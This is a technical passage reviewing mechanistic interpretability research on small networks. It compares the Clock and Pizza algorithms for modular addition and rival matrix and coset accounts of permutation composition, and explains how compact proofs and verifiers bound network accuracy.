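### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that differed in their attention. Model A gives both positions the same attention whatever the input is, so its attention can add embeddings but can't multiply them. Model B has ordinary attention. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two, but the results leave no doubt that Model A is the Pizza network and Model B the Clock network.)

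Model A can get only as far as the midpoint between the two embeddings, up to a change of scale. The midpoint's coordinates are

$$\tfrac12(\cos wa + \cos wb) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},$$
$$\tfrac12(\sin wa + \sin wb) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}.$$

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the network has to compute which line. The lines cut the disc into thin slices, which gave the algorithm its name.

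The midpoint's direction isn't yet the answer, because its angle is only half of $w(a+b)$. The first factor can also be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems, thanks to the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. It is exact at every multiple of 45 degrees and never off by more than about 0.17. If the midpoint is $(x, y)$, then

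$$|x| - |y| \approx \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b)).$$

The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The MLP layer can easily compute absolute values. Its nonlinear function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0, so $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$.

Scoring the answers as the Clock does gives

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

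This is the Clock's formula multiplied by a factor that depends only on the difference between the two inputs.

### The same sum with both algorithms

Suppose the modulus is 12 and the frequency is 1, so that neighbouring numbers are 30 degrees apart. The pairs (4, 4), (2, 6) and (1, 7) all add up to 8. For these pairs, the two formulas give the following logits to the right answer and to 9, its neighbour:

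| Pair | Extra factor | Clock: 8 | Clock: 9 | Pizza: 8 | Pizza: 9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (4, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
| (2, 6) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| (1, 7) | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For (2, 6), the Pizza algorithm still scores 8 highest, but by half as much. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish the first pair's sum, 8, from the second's, 10.

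With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, though some pairs nearly are. Extra circles help because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is often closer together on another.

Model A had learned three more circles that seemed to repair this weakness. Zhong and colleagues call them accompanying pizzas. Each one places the numbers at twice the frequency of its partner and contributes $-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$ to the logits. In the example, this adds 1 to the logit for 8 when the pair is (1, 7) and subtracts 1 when the pair is (4, 4). If the network weighted this contribution half as much as the ordinary Pizza's, the right answer would score 0.5 for (4, 4), 0.75 for (2, 6) and 0.5 for (1, 7), the highest score each time. These circles may matter mainly during training, since removing them from the finished Model A only lowered its accuracy to 99.7%.

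### Observations that separate the formulas

Both algorithms predict full accuracy and circular embeddings, so we can't use either observation to distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues therefore looked at how the logits depend on the inputs.

Their first measure is gradient symmetricity. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to the embedding of $a$ must have the same effect on a logit as the same change to the embedding of $b$. The researchers calculated the logit's gradient with respect to each embedding, which is how much the logit responds to a small change in each entry, and took the cosine similarity between the two gradients. The similarity is 100% if the gradients point the same way and 0% if they are at right angles. Averaged over 100 random combinations of $a$, $b$ and $c$, it was 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

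Model A's score is almost exactly what the Pizza predicts. Model B's score of 33% rules out a pure Pizza, but it is also higher than an exact Clock should produce. Differentiating the Clock's formula gives a similarity of $\cos(w(a-b))$, which averages zero over all pairs.

Distance irrelevance, their second measure, uses only the logits of right answers. The researchers grouped the pairs by the difference between $a$ and $b$ and calculated

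$$q = \frac{\text{average standard deviation within a group}}{\text{standard deviation over all pairs}}.$$

In an exact Pizza, all pairs with the same difference have the same logit, so $q$ is 0. In a Clock, the logit shouldn't depend on the difference, so any variation will be about as large among pairs with the same difference as among all pairs, and $q$ will be close to 1. $q$ was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B. Zhong and colleagues put typical Pizzas between 0 and 0.4 and typical Clocks between 0.4 and 1.

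They also examined the circles one at a time, a procedure they call circle isolation. They kept only two principal components of the embeddings (the directions along which the embeddings vary most), which is enough for one circle. With one circle, Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it was zero for certain differences between $a$ and $b$, as one would expect if their midpoints were near the centre. With its first three circles, Model A reached 91.4%. Model B reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle didn't depend on the difference between $a$ and $b$.

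With one circle, Model B's logits for right answers varied with the sum $a+b$, although the Clock's formula gives 1 for every sum. The researchers guessed that the network adds the angles almost perfectly but is less exact when it turns the result into logits.

The most direct comparison covered all of Model A's roughly 205,000 logits for each isolated circle. The Clock's formula explained 75.4% to 75.6% of their variance, and the Pizza's formula explained 99.2% to 99.3%. The formulas share the factor $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the Clock's would explain about 80% of the variance by this measure even if a network followed the Pizza's exactly. The Clock's 75% therefore doesn't mean that Model A is three-quarters Clock. The Pizza's formula leaves less than 1% of the variance unexplained, which is the informative result.

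Even so, a formula for the logits can fit more than one mechanism. Zhong and colleagues proved that any function that treats $a$ and $b$ alike and adds up multiples of their sines and cosines contains the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$. Logits that depend on $a-b$ are therefore a sign that the network began by adding embeddings, but they don't show what it did next. It could compare the midpoint with each answer's line directly, by computing $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)\cos(w(a+b-c)/2)|$. That gives the same logits as the Pizza for right answers but different ones for wrong answers, which is a good reason to compare all the logits. Zhong and colleagues say this variant isn't common in trained networks.

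### Reading the calculation from the weights

The Pizza algorithm requires the MLP layer to double an angle, and the logits alone don't show how. Zhong and colleagues traced the calculation in a related network that has no attention, adds the two embeddings and passes the sum through two ReLU layers. Accuracy stayed at 100% without the second ReLU. Most hidden units contributed to only one circle.

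For one circle, they wrote out the weights of the 44 units with a noticeable connection to it, then calculated the units' combined output at every angle $t$ around the circle. The output closely followed $8\cos(2t+2)$, a shifted and rescaled wave at twice the original frequency. This result is valuable because it comes from the weights and doesn't depend on the choice of a measure or a threshold.

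*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the evidence for doubling in the transformers themselves was weaker. There, Zhong and colleagues had listed the MLP layer's outputs for every input without explaining how its units produced them. The later paper describes the layer as carrying out numerical integration, which means approximating an integral by a sum. A standard identity shows how this could double an angle:

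$$\int_0^{2\pi} |\cos(t-\phi)|\cos 2\phi \; d\phi = \tfrac43\cos 2t.$$

Each unit can supply the term for one direction $\phi$, and the sum gets closer to the integral as the directions cover the circle more evenly. The approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is a crude version that uses only the directions 0 and 90 degrees. A network with dozens of units per circle can approximate the integral much more closely.

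### Mixtures and other solutions

To find out when networks learn each algorithm, Zhong and colleagues built transformers between Model A and Model B. They replaced the matrix of attention weights $M$ with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)J,$$

where $J$ is a matrix of ones and $\alpha$ is the attention rate. At $\alpha = 0$ attention is constant, as in Model A, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is ordinary, as in Model B. Among one-layer networks with circular embeddings, those with a low attention rate mostly looked like Pizzas and those with a high rate like Clocks. The switch came at a higher rate in wider networks. The researchers suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention, whose weights remain single numbers.

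The architecture influences which algorithm a network learns but does not determine it. After several attempts at a width of 1,024, training produced a network with ordinary attention that had a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which makes it a Pizza by the paper's criteria. One network with ordinary attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early in training that later faded. The gradual transition also suggests that some networks are hybrids, in which some circles work as Clocks and others as Pizzas. Such a network has no single algorithm, but one can still ask which algorithm each circle uses.

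A high distance irrelevance shows that a network isn't a typical Pizza, but it doesn't prove that the network is a Clock. When the researchers placed the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them, a network with one hidden layer also tended to score very high. This was a third kind of network, because it had no attention with which to multiply and the pattern of its logits looked similar to a Clock's but not the same.

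The comparison also leaves out most of the networks that learned the task. Only 34.31% of the successful one-layer transformers had embeddings that met the researchers' criterion for circularity. The figures were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% for those with two, three and four layers. The principal components of the others formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study.

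McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for these curves in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. In a network that adds modulo 91, they plotted pairs of principal components against each other. Two components with the same frequency formed a circle, while components with frequencies of 35 and 8 formed a looping curve. The strange curves could therefore come from plotting one coordinate from each of two different circles.

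This explains some of the pictures, but not the low percentages. Zhong and colleagues' criterion scores each of the first four components separately, by how well a single wave describes it, so the way components are paired in a plot doesn't affect the score. A network fails only if a single wave describes some of these components poorly. That could happen because the principal components mix two circles of similar size, in which case the network might still be a Clock or a Pizza, or because the network uses another algorithm.

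### An approximate Chinese remainder algorithm

McCracken and colleagues aim more broadly to show that Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention all carry out one abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem. If a modulus is a product of numbers that share no factors, we can identify a sum from its remainders when divided by each of those numbers. With a modulus of 12, which is 3 × 4, the sum 8 is in the set {2, 5, 8, 11}, whose members leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. It is also in the set {0, 4, 8}, whose members leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 4. Only 8 is in both sets. Mathematicians call such evenly spaced sets cosets.

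A prime modulus like 59 has no useful cosets because it has no factors other than 1 and itself, but a wave can pick out a similar set of numbers. A unit with a frequency of 15 completes 15 cycles over the 59 numbers, or one every 3.93 numbers. If it responds strongly to some number, it responds almost as strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below, and a little less to those 8 away. McCracken and colleagues call a set like this an approximate coset.

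The distance between its members, 4 in this case, is the step size, the number that gives 1 modulo 59 when multiplied by the frequency ($15 \times 4 = 60$). The researchers use it to compare units with different frequencies, by a procedure they call remapping. They plot a unit's response to inputs in the order 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on, wrapping around at 59, instead of 0, 1, 2, 3. The 15 cycles then become a single smooth wave. After remapping, units from a Clock, a Pizza and a network without attention looked the same.

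The proposed algorithm picks a handful of frequencies at random. For each one, it has units that respond to approximate cosets containing the right answer. It then adds up their votes, and only the right answer gets strong support from every frequency. Model A's main circles have frequencies of 17, 3 and 44, and for this purpose 44 is equivalent to 15, because $59 - 44 = 15$. If each frequency contributes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, the votes are:

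| Frequency | Right answer | 4 too high | 20 too high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 17 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Total | 3.00 | 1.86 | 1.94 |

Frequency 15 barely separates the right answer from one that is 4 too high, and frequency 3 barely separates it from one that is 20 too high. With both frequencies together, no wrong answer scores above 1.94.

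McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies a network needs to give the correct answer a comfortable lead, and find that the number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. To check this, they trained networks with moduli from below ten to several thousand, and logarithmic curves fitted the number of learned frequencies very well. The one known exception is a network with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learns about half as many frequencies as the modulus. Adding a layer or trainable embeddings reduces the number.

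### Whether the common algorithm ends the rivalry

The account explains why networks of both kinds use several frequencies, and it makes a prediction about their number that could have proved wrong. But it is more abstract than the Clock and the Pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard method for searching a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They accept that Clock and Pizza circuits may compute the votes very differently, and in an appendix they place the common algorithm at Marr's computational level. An account at that level is compatible with both mechanisms, so we can't use it to decide between them.

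Remapping doesn't help with this either, because a Clock and a Pizza can use the same frequency in different ways. Remapping removes the difference between a circle with frequency 15 and one with frequency 17, which is reasonable because relabelling the numbers in this way preserves addition.

The estimate of how many frequencies a network needs uses the Clock's formula, in which each frequency contributes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ with equal weight. A Pizza multiplies each contribution by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. If $a$ and $b$ differ by 2, this factor is 0.03 for frequency 15, 0.24 for frequency 17 and 0.95 for frequency 3. The right answer then scores 1.21 and the closest wrong answer 1.08, so the lead shrinks from 1.06 to 0.14. The two mechanisms can therefore need different numbers of frequencies for the same lead, and a Pizza benefits more from learning accompanying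 circles.

Some of the other evidence for the common algorithm is not a very severe test of it. The paper proves that its units respond only on approximate cosets, but according to an appendix, any wave-shaped unit satisfies the theorem. The definition sets no useful limit on the size of an approximate coset, so one can cover the whole positive half of a wave.

The evidence about the modulus's factors is also hard to weigh. With a modulus of 66, networks were more likely to learn frequencies that gave exact cosets, which the paper calls strong evidence that they tend to behave like the Chinese remainder theorem. With a modulus of 91 (7 × 13), networks without attention showed no such bias across 100,000 training runs, which the paper calls strong evidence that prime and composite moduli lead to the same solution. If the account is compatible with both results, neither supports it much. The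 paper nevertheless expresses hope of extending the account to other tasks, including the composition of permutations.

One of their findings does bear directly on the choice between Clock and Pizza. They examined the value that each unit in the first MLP layer computes before applying its ReLU. In nearly all cases, including networks with ordinary attention, it was close to

$$\cos(wa + \phi_a) + \cos(wb + \phi_b),$$

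where the phases $\phi_a$ and $\phi_b$ say where each wave peaks. This is a sum of one wave in $a$ and one in $b$. If attention had already added the angles, as the Clock requires, the units should have received a wave in $a+b$.

### Discs, circles and doughnuts

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a test in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. For each pair of inputs, they treated the values of all first-layer units with the same frequency as a single point, and worked out what shape the points should form.

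If each unit has equal phases for $a$ and $b$, the values depend on only two quantities, because

$$\cos(wa+\phi) + \cos(wb+\phi) = (\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi.$$

These quantities are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, so the points fill a disc. If the phases differ, the values generally depend on all four sines and cosines, and the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In a Clock, only the angle of the sum should matter, so the points should form a circle.

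The researchers downloaded a Pizza network and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance, which would fit either a disc or a circle, but the plotted points spread across a disc. The units in both networks were also most active when $a$ and $b$ were close together. Zhong and colleagues had supposed that pairs with the same sum end up at the same point after a Clock adds the angles, but they evidently did not in the MLP layer's inputs.

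Results from many more networks support this. The team trained 703 networks of each of four kinds: constant attention, ordinary attention, added embeddings without attention, and embeddings placed side by side without attention. They recorded which input pair made each unit most active. The two kinds with attention had very similar distributions, although the small difference was statistically significant. Only the side-by-side networks, which formed a torus, clearly differed.

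The researchers also counted the holes in the shapes from 100 training runs for each architecture and depth. This distinguishes a disc (no holes) from a circle (one loop) and a torus (two loops and an enclosed hollow). The first layer usually contained a disc in every kind of network except the side-by-side kind. Later layers contained a disc or a circle. Some apparent discs in the final logits were probably circles with holes too small for the method to detect.

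Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. This challenges the original classification more strongly than the common algorithm does, because they dispute what Model B does at the level where the Clock and the Pizza are rival explanations. Their account also explains why the side-by-side networks could look like Clocks by one measure. With separate phases for $a$ and $b$, the units can cover all differences about equally well, so the logits need not depend on the difference.

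But their data show that ordinary attention still makes a difference. They recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, for all combinations of inputs and answers, and found that neither always separates constant from ordinary attention. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, however, the two kinds of network were 0.775 apart in gradient symmetricity, a difference the researchers label very strong. They were only 0.208 apart in distance irrelevance. By both measures, the networks with attention were also far from those that simply add embeddings, even though all three kinds form a disc.

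An appendix gives a likely reason. In networks with ordinary attention, some first-layer units carry a wave in $a+b$ in addition to the usual sum of two waves. The researchers conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinear layer, which does a little of the multiplication that the Clock needs. A mixture like this would fit Model B's gradient symmetricity, which is too low for a Pizza and too high for an exact Clock.

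It is less clear whether the mixture can explain Model B's logits, which showed no dependence on the difference even with a single circle. The disc appears in the inputs to the MLP layer, but in these transformers the attention output also reaches the logits without passing through that layer. A Clock-like signal might therefore affect the logits more than the units suggest.

An interchange intervention could help settle this. Researchers could replace the part of Model B's post-attention state that belongs to one circle with the same part from another pair with the same sum. In the example with a modulus of 12, they would copy it from (1, 7) to (4, 4). This would leave every logit unchanged in an exact Clock but remove this circle's contribution in a Pizza. If the network is a mixture, the size of the change would show how much each mechanism contributes, and repeating the swap separately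 for the MLP layer and the direct route would show where each one operates.

### Circles in modular multiplication

Similar structures appear in networks that multiply. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer can turn modular multiplication into addition by using discrete logarithms, the exponents that express each number as a power of a fixed base. With a modulus of 7 and a base of 3, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. The embeddings formed regular waves when the numbers were ordered by their logarithms. For a modulus of 113, about 80% of training runs produced this structure.

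*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) also covers moduli that are not prime, for which some numbers have no logarithm of this kind. It reports torus-like patterns in the embeddings across different moduli and random starting points. Each point in these patterns stands for a single number, whereas each point in Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' torus stands for a pair, so the resemblance doesn't show that the networks combine their inputs in the same way.

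Regular embeddings are not enough to justify the name "Discrete-Log Clock". A network that adds logarithms could add their angles, as a Clock does, or find the midpoint between them, as a Pizza does, and both methods would start from the same circular embeddings.

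## Evidence from proofs: rival accounts of composing permutations

Modular addition is one of a family of tasks that involve combining elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set. One element leaves every other unchanged when combined with it, each element has an inverse that undoes it, and the grouping of a longer combination doesn't affect the result. The numbers on a clock face form a group under addition, and so do the 120 permutations of five objects under composition, which means applying one after another.

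Two teams trained the same kind of small network to compose permutations of five objects but disagreed about how it does so. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found almost no evidence of matrix multiplication and concluded that the network uses cosets, which are certain subsets of the group of permutations. A third team later turned explanations of these networks into mathematical proofs about the networks' accuracy, which gave a new way to compare the explanations.

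### Permutations of three cups

Suppose three cups stand in places 1, 2 and 3. We can write a permutation as the list of places it moves the cups to, so 312 moves the first cup to place 3, the second to place 1 and the third to place 2. The six permutations are 123 (which changes nothing), 132, 213, 231, 312 and 321.

The product $xy$ means doing $y$ first and then $x$. If $y$ is 213 and $x$ is 132, the cup in place 1 goes to place 2 and then to place 3, and the product is 312. Doing them in the opposite order gives 231, so the order matters, unlike in addition.

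A matrix representation $\rho$ gives each permutation a matrix, in such a way that multiplying the matrices composes the permutations. In the simplest one, $\rho(x)$ has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if $x$ moves the cup in place $j$ to place $i$, and 0 everywhere else. The product above becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

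These matrices never change a vector with three equal entries. Leaving out that direction gives 2×2 matrices that rotate or reflect a triangle. Mathematicians call this smaller representation irreducible because it can't be split any further. The corresponding "standard" representation for five objects uses 4×4 matrices. The sign representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as {123, 132}, the permutations that don't move the cup in place 1. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a coset. Applying 213 after each member gives {213, 231}, which both move the first cup to place 2. Cosets formed this way sort the permutations by where the first cup goes. If we apply the fixed element before each member instead, the cosets sort the permutations by which cup ends up in place 1.

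### Matrices or cosets

The network has one layer of hidden units. Unit $i$ adds a number $L_i(x)$ that depends on one input to a number $R_i(y)$ that depends on the other, and applies a ReLU. The output layer then combines the units into a logit for each possible answer $z$:

$$f(z) = \sum_i U_i(z)\,\text{ReLU}(L_i(x) + R_i(y)),$$

plus a constant for each $z$.

In Chughtai and colleagues' account, the embeddings contain $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, and the hidden units multiply them to get $\rho(xy)$. The output layer scores each $z$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1})$, where $z^{-1}$ is the inverse of $z$. With the 3×3 matrices, this trace is the number of cups that end up in the same place under $xy$ as under $z$. The correct $z$ scores 3, three of the wrong ones score 1, and the other two score 0. When the group is modular addition, the matrices are rotations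 and the algorithm is the Clock.

Chughtai and colleagues examined one network with 128 hidden units in detail. Its logits correlated at 0.77 with the traces for the standard representation and at 0.51 with those for the sign representation, but not with those for any other representation. The input embeddings could have varied in 120 dimensions, but nearly all their variance lay in the 17 dimensions of these two representations. They also recovered the 4×4 matrices for $\rho(xy)$ almost exactly from the hidden units. When they removed the directions that encode those matrices, the network did worse than guessing.

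In the coset account, each unit helps check one fact about the product, for example whether $xy$ moves the first cup to place 3. It does if $y$ moves the cup to some place and $x$ then moves whatever is there to place 3. Let places 1, 2 and 3 have the values 1, 0 and −1. Let $L(x)$ be the value of the place whose cup $x$ moves to place 3, and let $R(y)$ be minus the value of the place where $y$ puts the first cup. The sum $L(x) + R(y)$ is zero exactly when these two places are the same.

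If $y$ = 213 and $x$ = 132, $y$ moves the first cup to place 2 and $x$ fills place 3 from place 2, so the sum is 0 and the unit does not fire. If $x$ is 321 instead, it fills place 3 from place 1, so the sum is 1 and the unit fires. The output layer then lowers the logits of the permutations that move the first cup to place 3, relative to the others. The unit also does not fire when the sum is negative, so other units have to handle those cases.

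Stander and colleagues came to this account after noticing that one unit took only a few distinct values. For each unit, they divided the variance of its values within the cosets of a subgroup by the overall variance, and searched all 156 subgroups for the lowest ratio. In their 128 networks for five objects and 100 networks for six, more than 99.2% of units scored below 1, and most of those scored below one millionth. Removing the units that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

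### Why the evidence fitted both

The weights can have both properties at once. In the example with the cups, row 3 of $\rho(x)$ has its single 1 in the column for the place from which $x$ fills place 3. Therefore

$$L(x) = \rho(x)_{31} - \rho(x)_{33}.$$

The six values of $L$ are constant on cosets, and they are also a weighted sum of the entries of a representation matrix. So researchers will find either cosets or representations in the weights, depending on which they look for.

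Similarly, Stander and colleagues point out that a network counting the cosets that contain both $xy$ and $z$ would produce logits that correlate with the trace. With three cups, the count and the trace are identical, because each coset stands for one cup moving to one place. The recovered matrices are also weaker evidence than they seem, because each entry of the 3×3 version of $\rho(xy)$ shows whether the product is in a particular coset. Hidden units that check cosets would therefore also carry information about the matrix.

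The matrix multiplication account doesn't explain why the units are constant on cosets, and the coset account doesn't explain why each unit uses only one irreducible representation. For example, the values 2, 1 and 0 would identify the same cosets as 1, 0 and −1, but they would add a constant to $L$, and the trained networks avoid such constants.

Stander and colleagues had also tested their account by intervening on the networks. For instance, they expected that reversing the sign of both $L$ and $R$ would do no harm, because matching values would still cancel, while reversing only one would be disastrous. The results agreed. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, there are no useful cosets, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm.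 The table gives the average accuracy over 128 networks of each kind:

| Intervention | Permutations of five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with a mean of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
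| Add noise with a mean of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention changed both kinds of network in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the results it predicted are weak evidence for it, because they also occurred in networks that must work differently.

### A unified account

Wu and colleagues thought that both teams had described individual units correctly but had not explained how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues left the ReLU step unexplained. Stander and colleagues required $L$ and $R$ to cancel for the right products, but many choices of values would meet this requirement, and some would also give sums close to zero for wrong products.

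The missing piece is that the units share their values. For three cups, the circuit has nine units, one for each combination of a cup and a destination, and they all use the same values $v$ for the places (1, 0 and −1 above). Writing $z(j)$ for the place to which $z$ moves cup $j$, the logits are, up to a constant,

$$f(z) = -\sum_{j} \text{ReLU}\big(v(x^{-1}(z(j))) - v(y(j))\big).$$

If $z = xy$, then $x^{-1}(z(j)) = y(j)$ for every cup $j$, so every term is zero. Two of the wrong answers score −1 and the other three score −2. These scores are the same for all 36 pairs of inputs because they depend only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$. The general version replaces the cups with a set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute among themselves. For the 2×2 matrices, these vectors could be the three corners of the triangle.

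This circuit's outputs would have looked a lot like those of matrix multiplication. Its six scores correlate at 0.89 with the trace, so the trace would explain 80% of their variance. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined, the two traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

The account also explains two earlier puzzles. Stander and colleagues had found it strange that replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the network's errors. In the full circuit, the positive and negative differences add up to zero, so the ReLU outputs add up to half the sum of the absolute values, and the replacement doubles the logits. Chughtai and colleagues had been surprised that networks learned the standard representation much more often than another representation with matrices of the same size. The smallest circuit for the standard representation needs 5 vectors and therefore 25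 units, while the other needs 10 vectors and 100 units. Ranking all the representations by how few vectors they need gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them.

### From an explanation to a proof

To test their account, Wu and colleagues used a method from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The method uses a program, called a verifier, that takes a network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. The bound must be valid for every network, even if the explanation behind it is wrong. The program's calculation then amounts to a proof, and a faster program gives a shorter proof. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the network, the verifier has to assume the worst case.

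Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the number that gets the most attention. The researchers wrote 102 verifiers that use this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Verifier | Calculations needed | Average guaranteed accuracy |
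|---|---:|---:|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Also use the way attention grows with a number's size | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second verifier works because attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third verifier's proof is another 16 times shorter, but it guarantees a much lower accuracy because the networks follow the explanation only approximately. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the simplification better.

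A good explanation should therefore give a tight bound quickly. Neither quality is enough on its own, since running every input gives a perfect bound without any explanation, and a program that always returns zero gives a valid but loose bound very quickly.

### Bounds for the permutation networks

For the permutation networks, the verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the margin $M$, the smallest amount by which the idealised network's logit for the right answer exceeds its logit for any wrong one. It then uses the differences between the two networks' weights to bound how far the real logits can be from the ideal ones. If an error within that bound can't overturn the margin, the real network must also give the right answer.

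In the cups example, $M$ is 1. If every real logit is within 0.3 of its ideal value, the right answer still leads by at least 0.4, so the network is right on all 36 pairs. If the limit is 0.6, the verifier can't guarantee any answer, even though the network might get them all right. The explanation saves work because the ideal scores are the same for every pair, so the verifier can find $M$ by running the idealised network on one pair instead of all 36.

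Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the permutations of five objects. Running all 14,400 input pairs took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and gave an average accuracy of 100%. The verifier for the unified account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. Its average bound was only 50.4% because the bound was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for the rest.

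Many of the failures occurred because the units in a network didn't share the same values or because some of the required units were missing. The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks without either problem, which means it was practically zero for the other 45. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had reported, so those properties can't be a full explanation. They don't distinguish the networks that fit the unified account from those that work in some other, still unknown way.

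The verifier for the coset account could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. It found a positive lead in the idealised networks, but the possible error was always larger than the lead. This result counts less against the coset account than it might seem to, because Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal explanation into a program themselves, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. They reported no separate verifier for the matrix account, which doesn't specify how the ReLUs carry out the multiplication. The comparison shows that the unified account is more complete, but it doesn't rank the two older accounts against each other.

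A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a useless bound is only weak evidence against it. Interventions are the opposite, since they are better at refuting explanations than supporting them.

### What a tight bound leaves open

A tight bound proves that the described structure is enough to produce the accuracy, given how closely the real weights follow it. This is stronger than showing that an algorithm gives the right answers, because the verifier compares the real weights with those of an idealised network. If the two networks had the same outputs but very different weights, the bound would be useless.

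The proof doesn't show that the structure is the only one that would suffice. Another description of the same weights might give an equally tight bound in the same time, and choosing between the two would then require a further criterion, such as simplicity. The proof also doesn't cover anything too small to change the top answer, so a second mechanism could contribute to the remaining differences between the real and ideal logits. Wu and colleagues also tried to bound the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as its top answer, but they got no meaningful result.

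The unified account covers fewer networks for other groups. For permutations of four objects, 48% of networks had one of the two known problems, and for the even permutations of five, 78% did. Wu and colleagues suspect that networks with missing units approximate the full sum using only some of its terms, much as the modular addition networks seem to approximate an integral.

Larger networks present a more basic difficulty. Gross and colleagues found that the worst-case combination of small unexplained errors in several matrices can be far larger than the actual error. When they simplified each matrix separately, the bound became useless. They doubt that a short explanation always exists for why such errors don't build up in practice, and suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases.

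*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing both the accuracy and the simplicity of mechanistic explanations. But people have had to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to using them on larger models. It proposes deriving them from a sparse crosscoder, a tool trained to describe a network's activations as combinations of a few features. Crosscoders trained with an added penalty preserved a significant share of the model's performance when restricted to the most important feature for each neuron and input. But their reconstructions were less faithful in deeper layers, and a proof would have to allow for the worst effect those errors could have.

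## Testing the methods on networks whose mechanism is known

A compact proof is valid even if the explanation behind it is wrong, but probes, ablations and interchange interventions can support a false explanation, and sometimes do. We can't measure how often this happens on networks whose mechanism nobody knows, so several teams have tried such methods on systems that people built, where they could check the answers.

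### What makes a test severe

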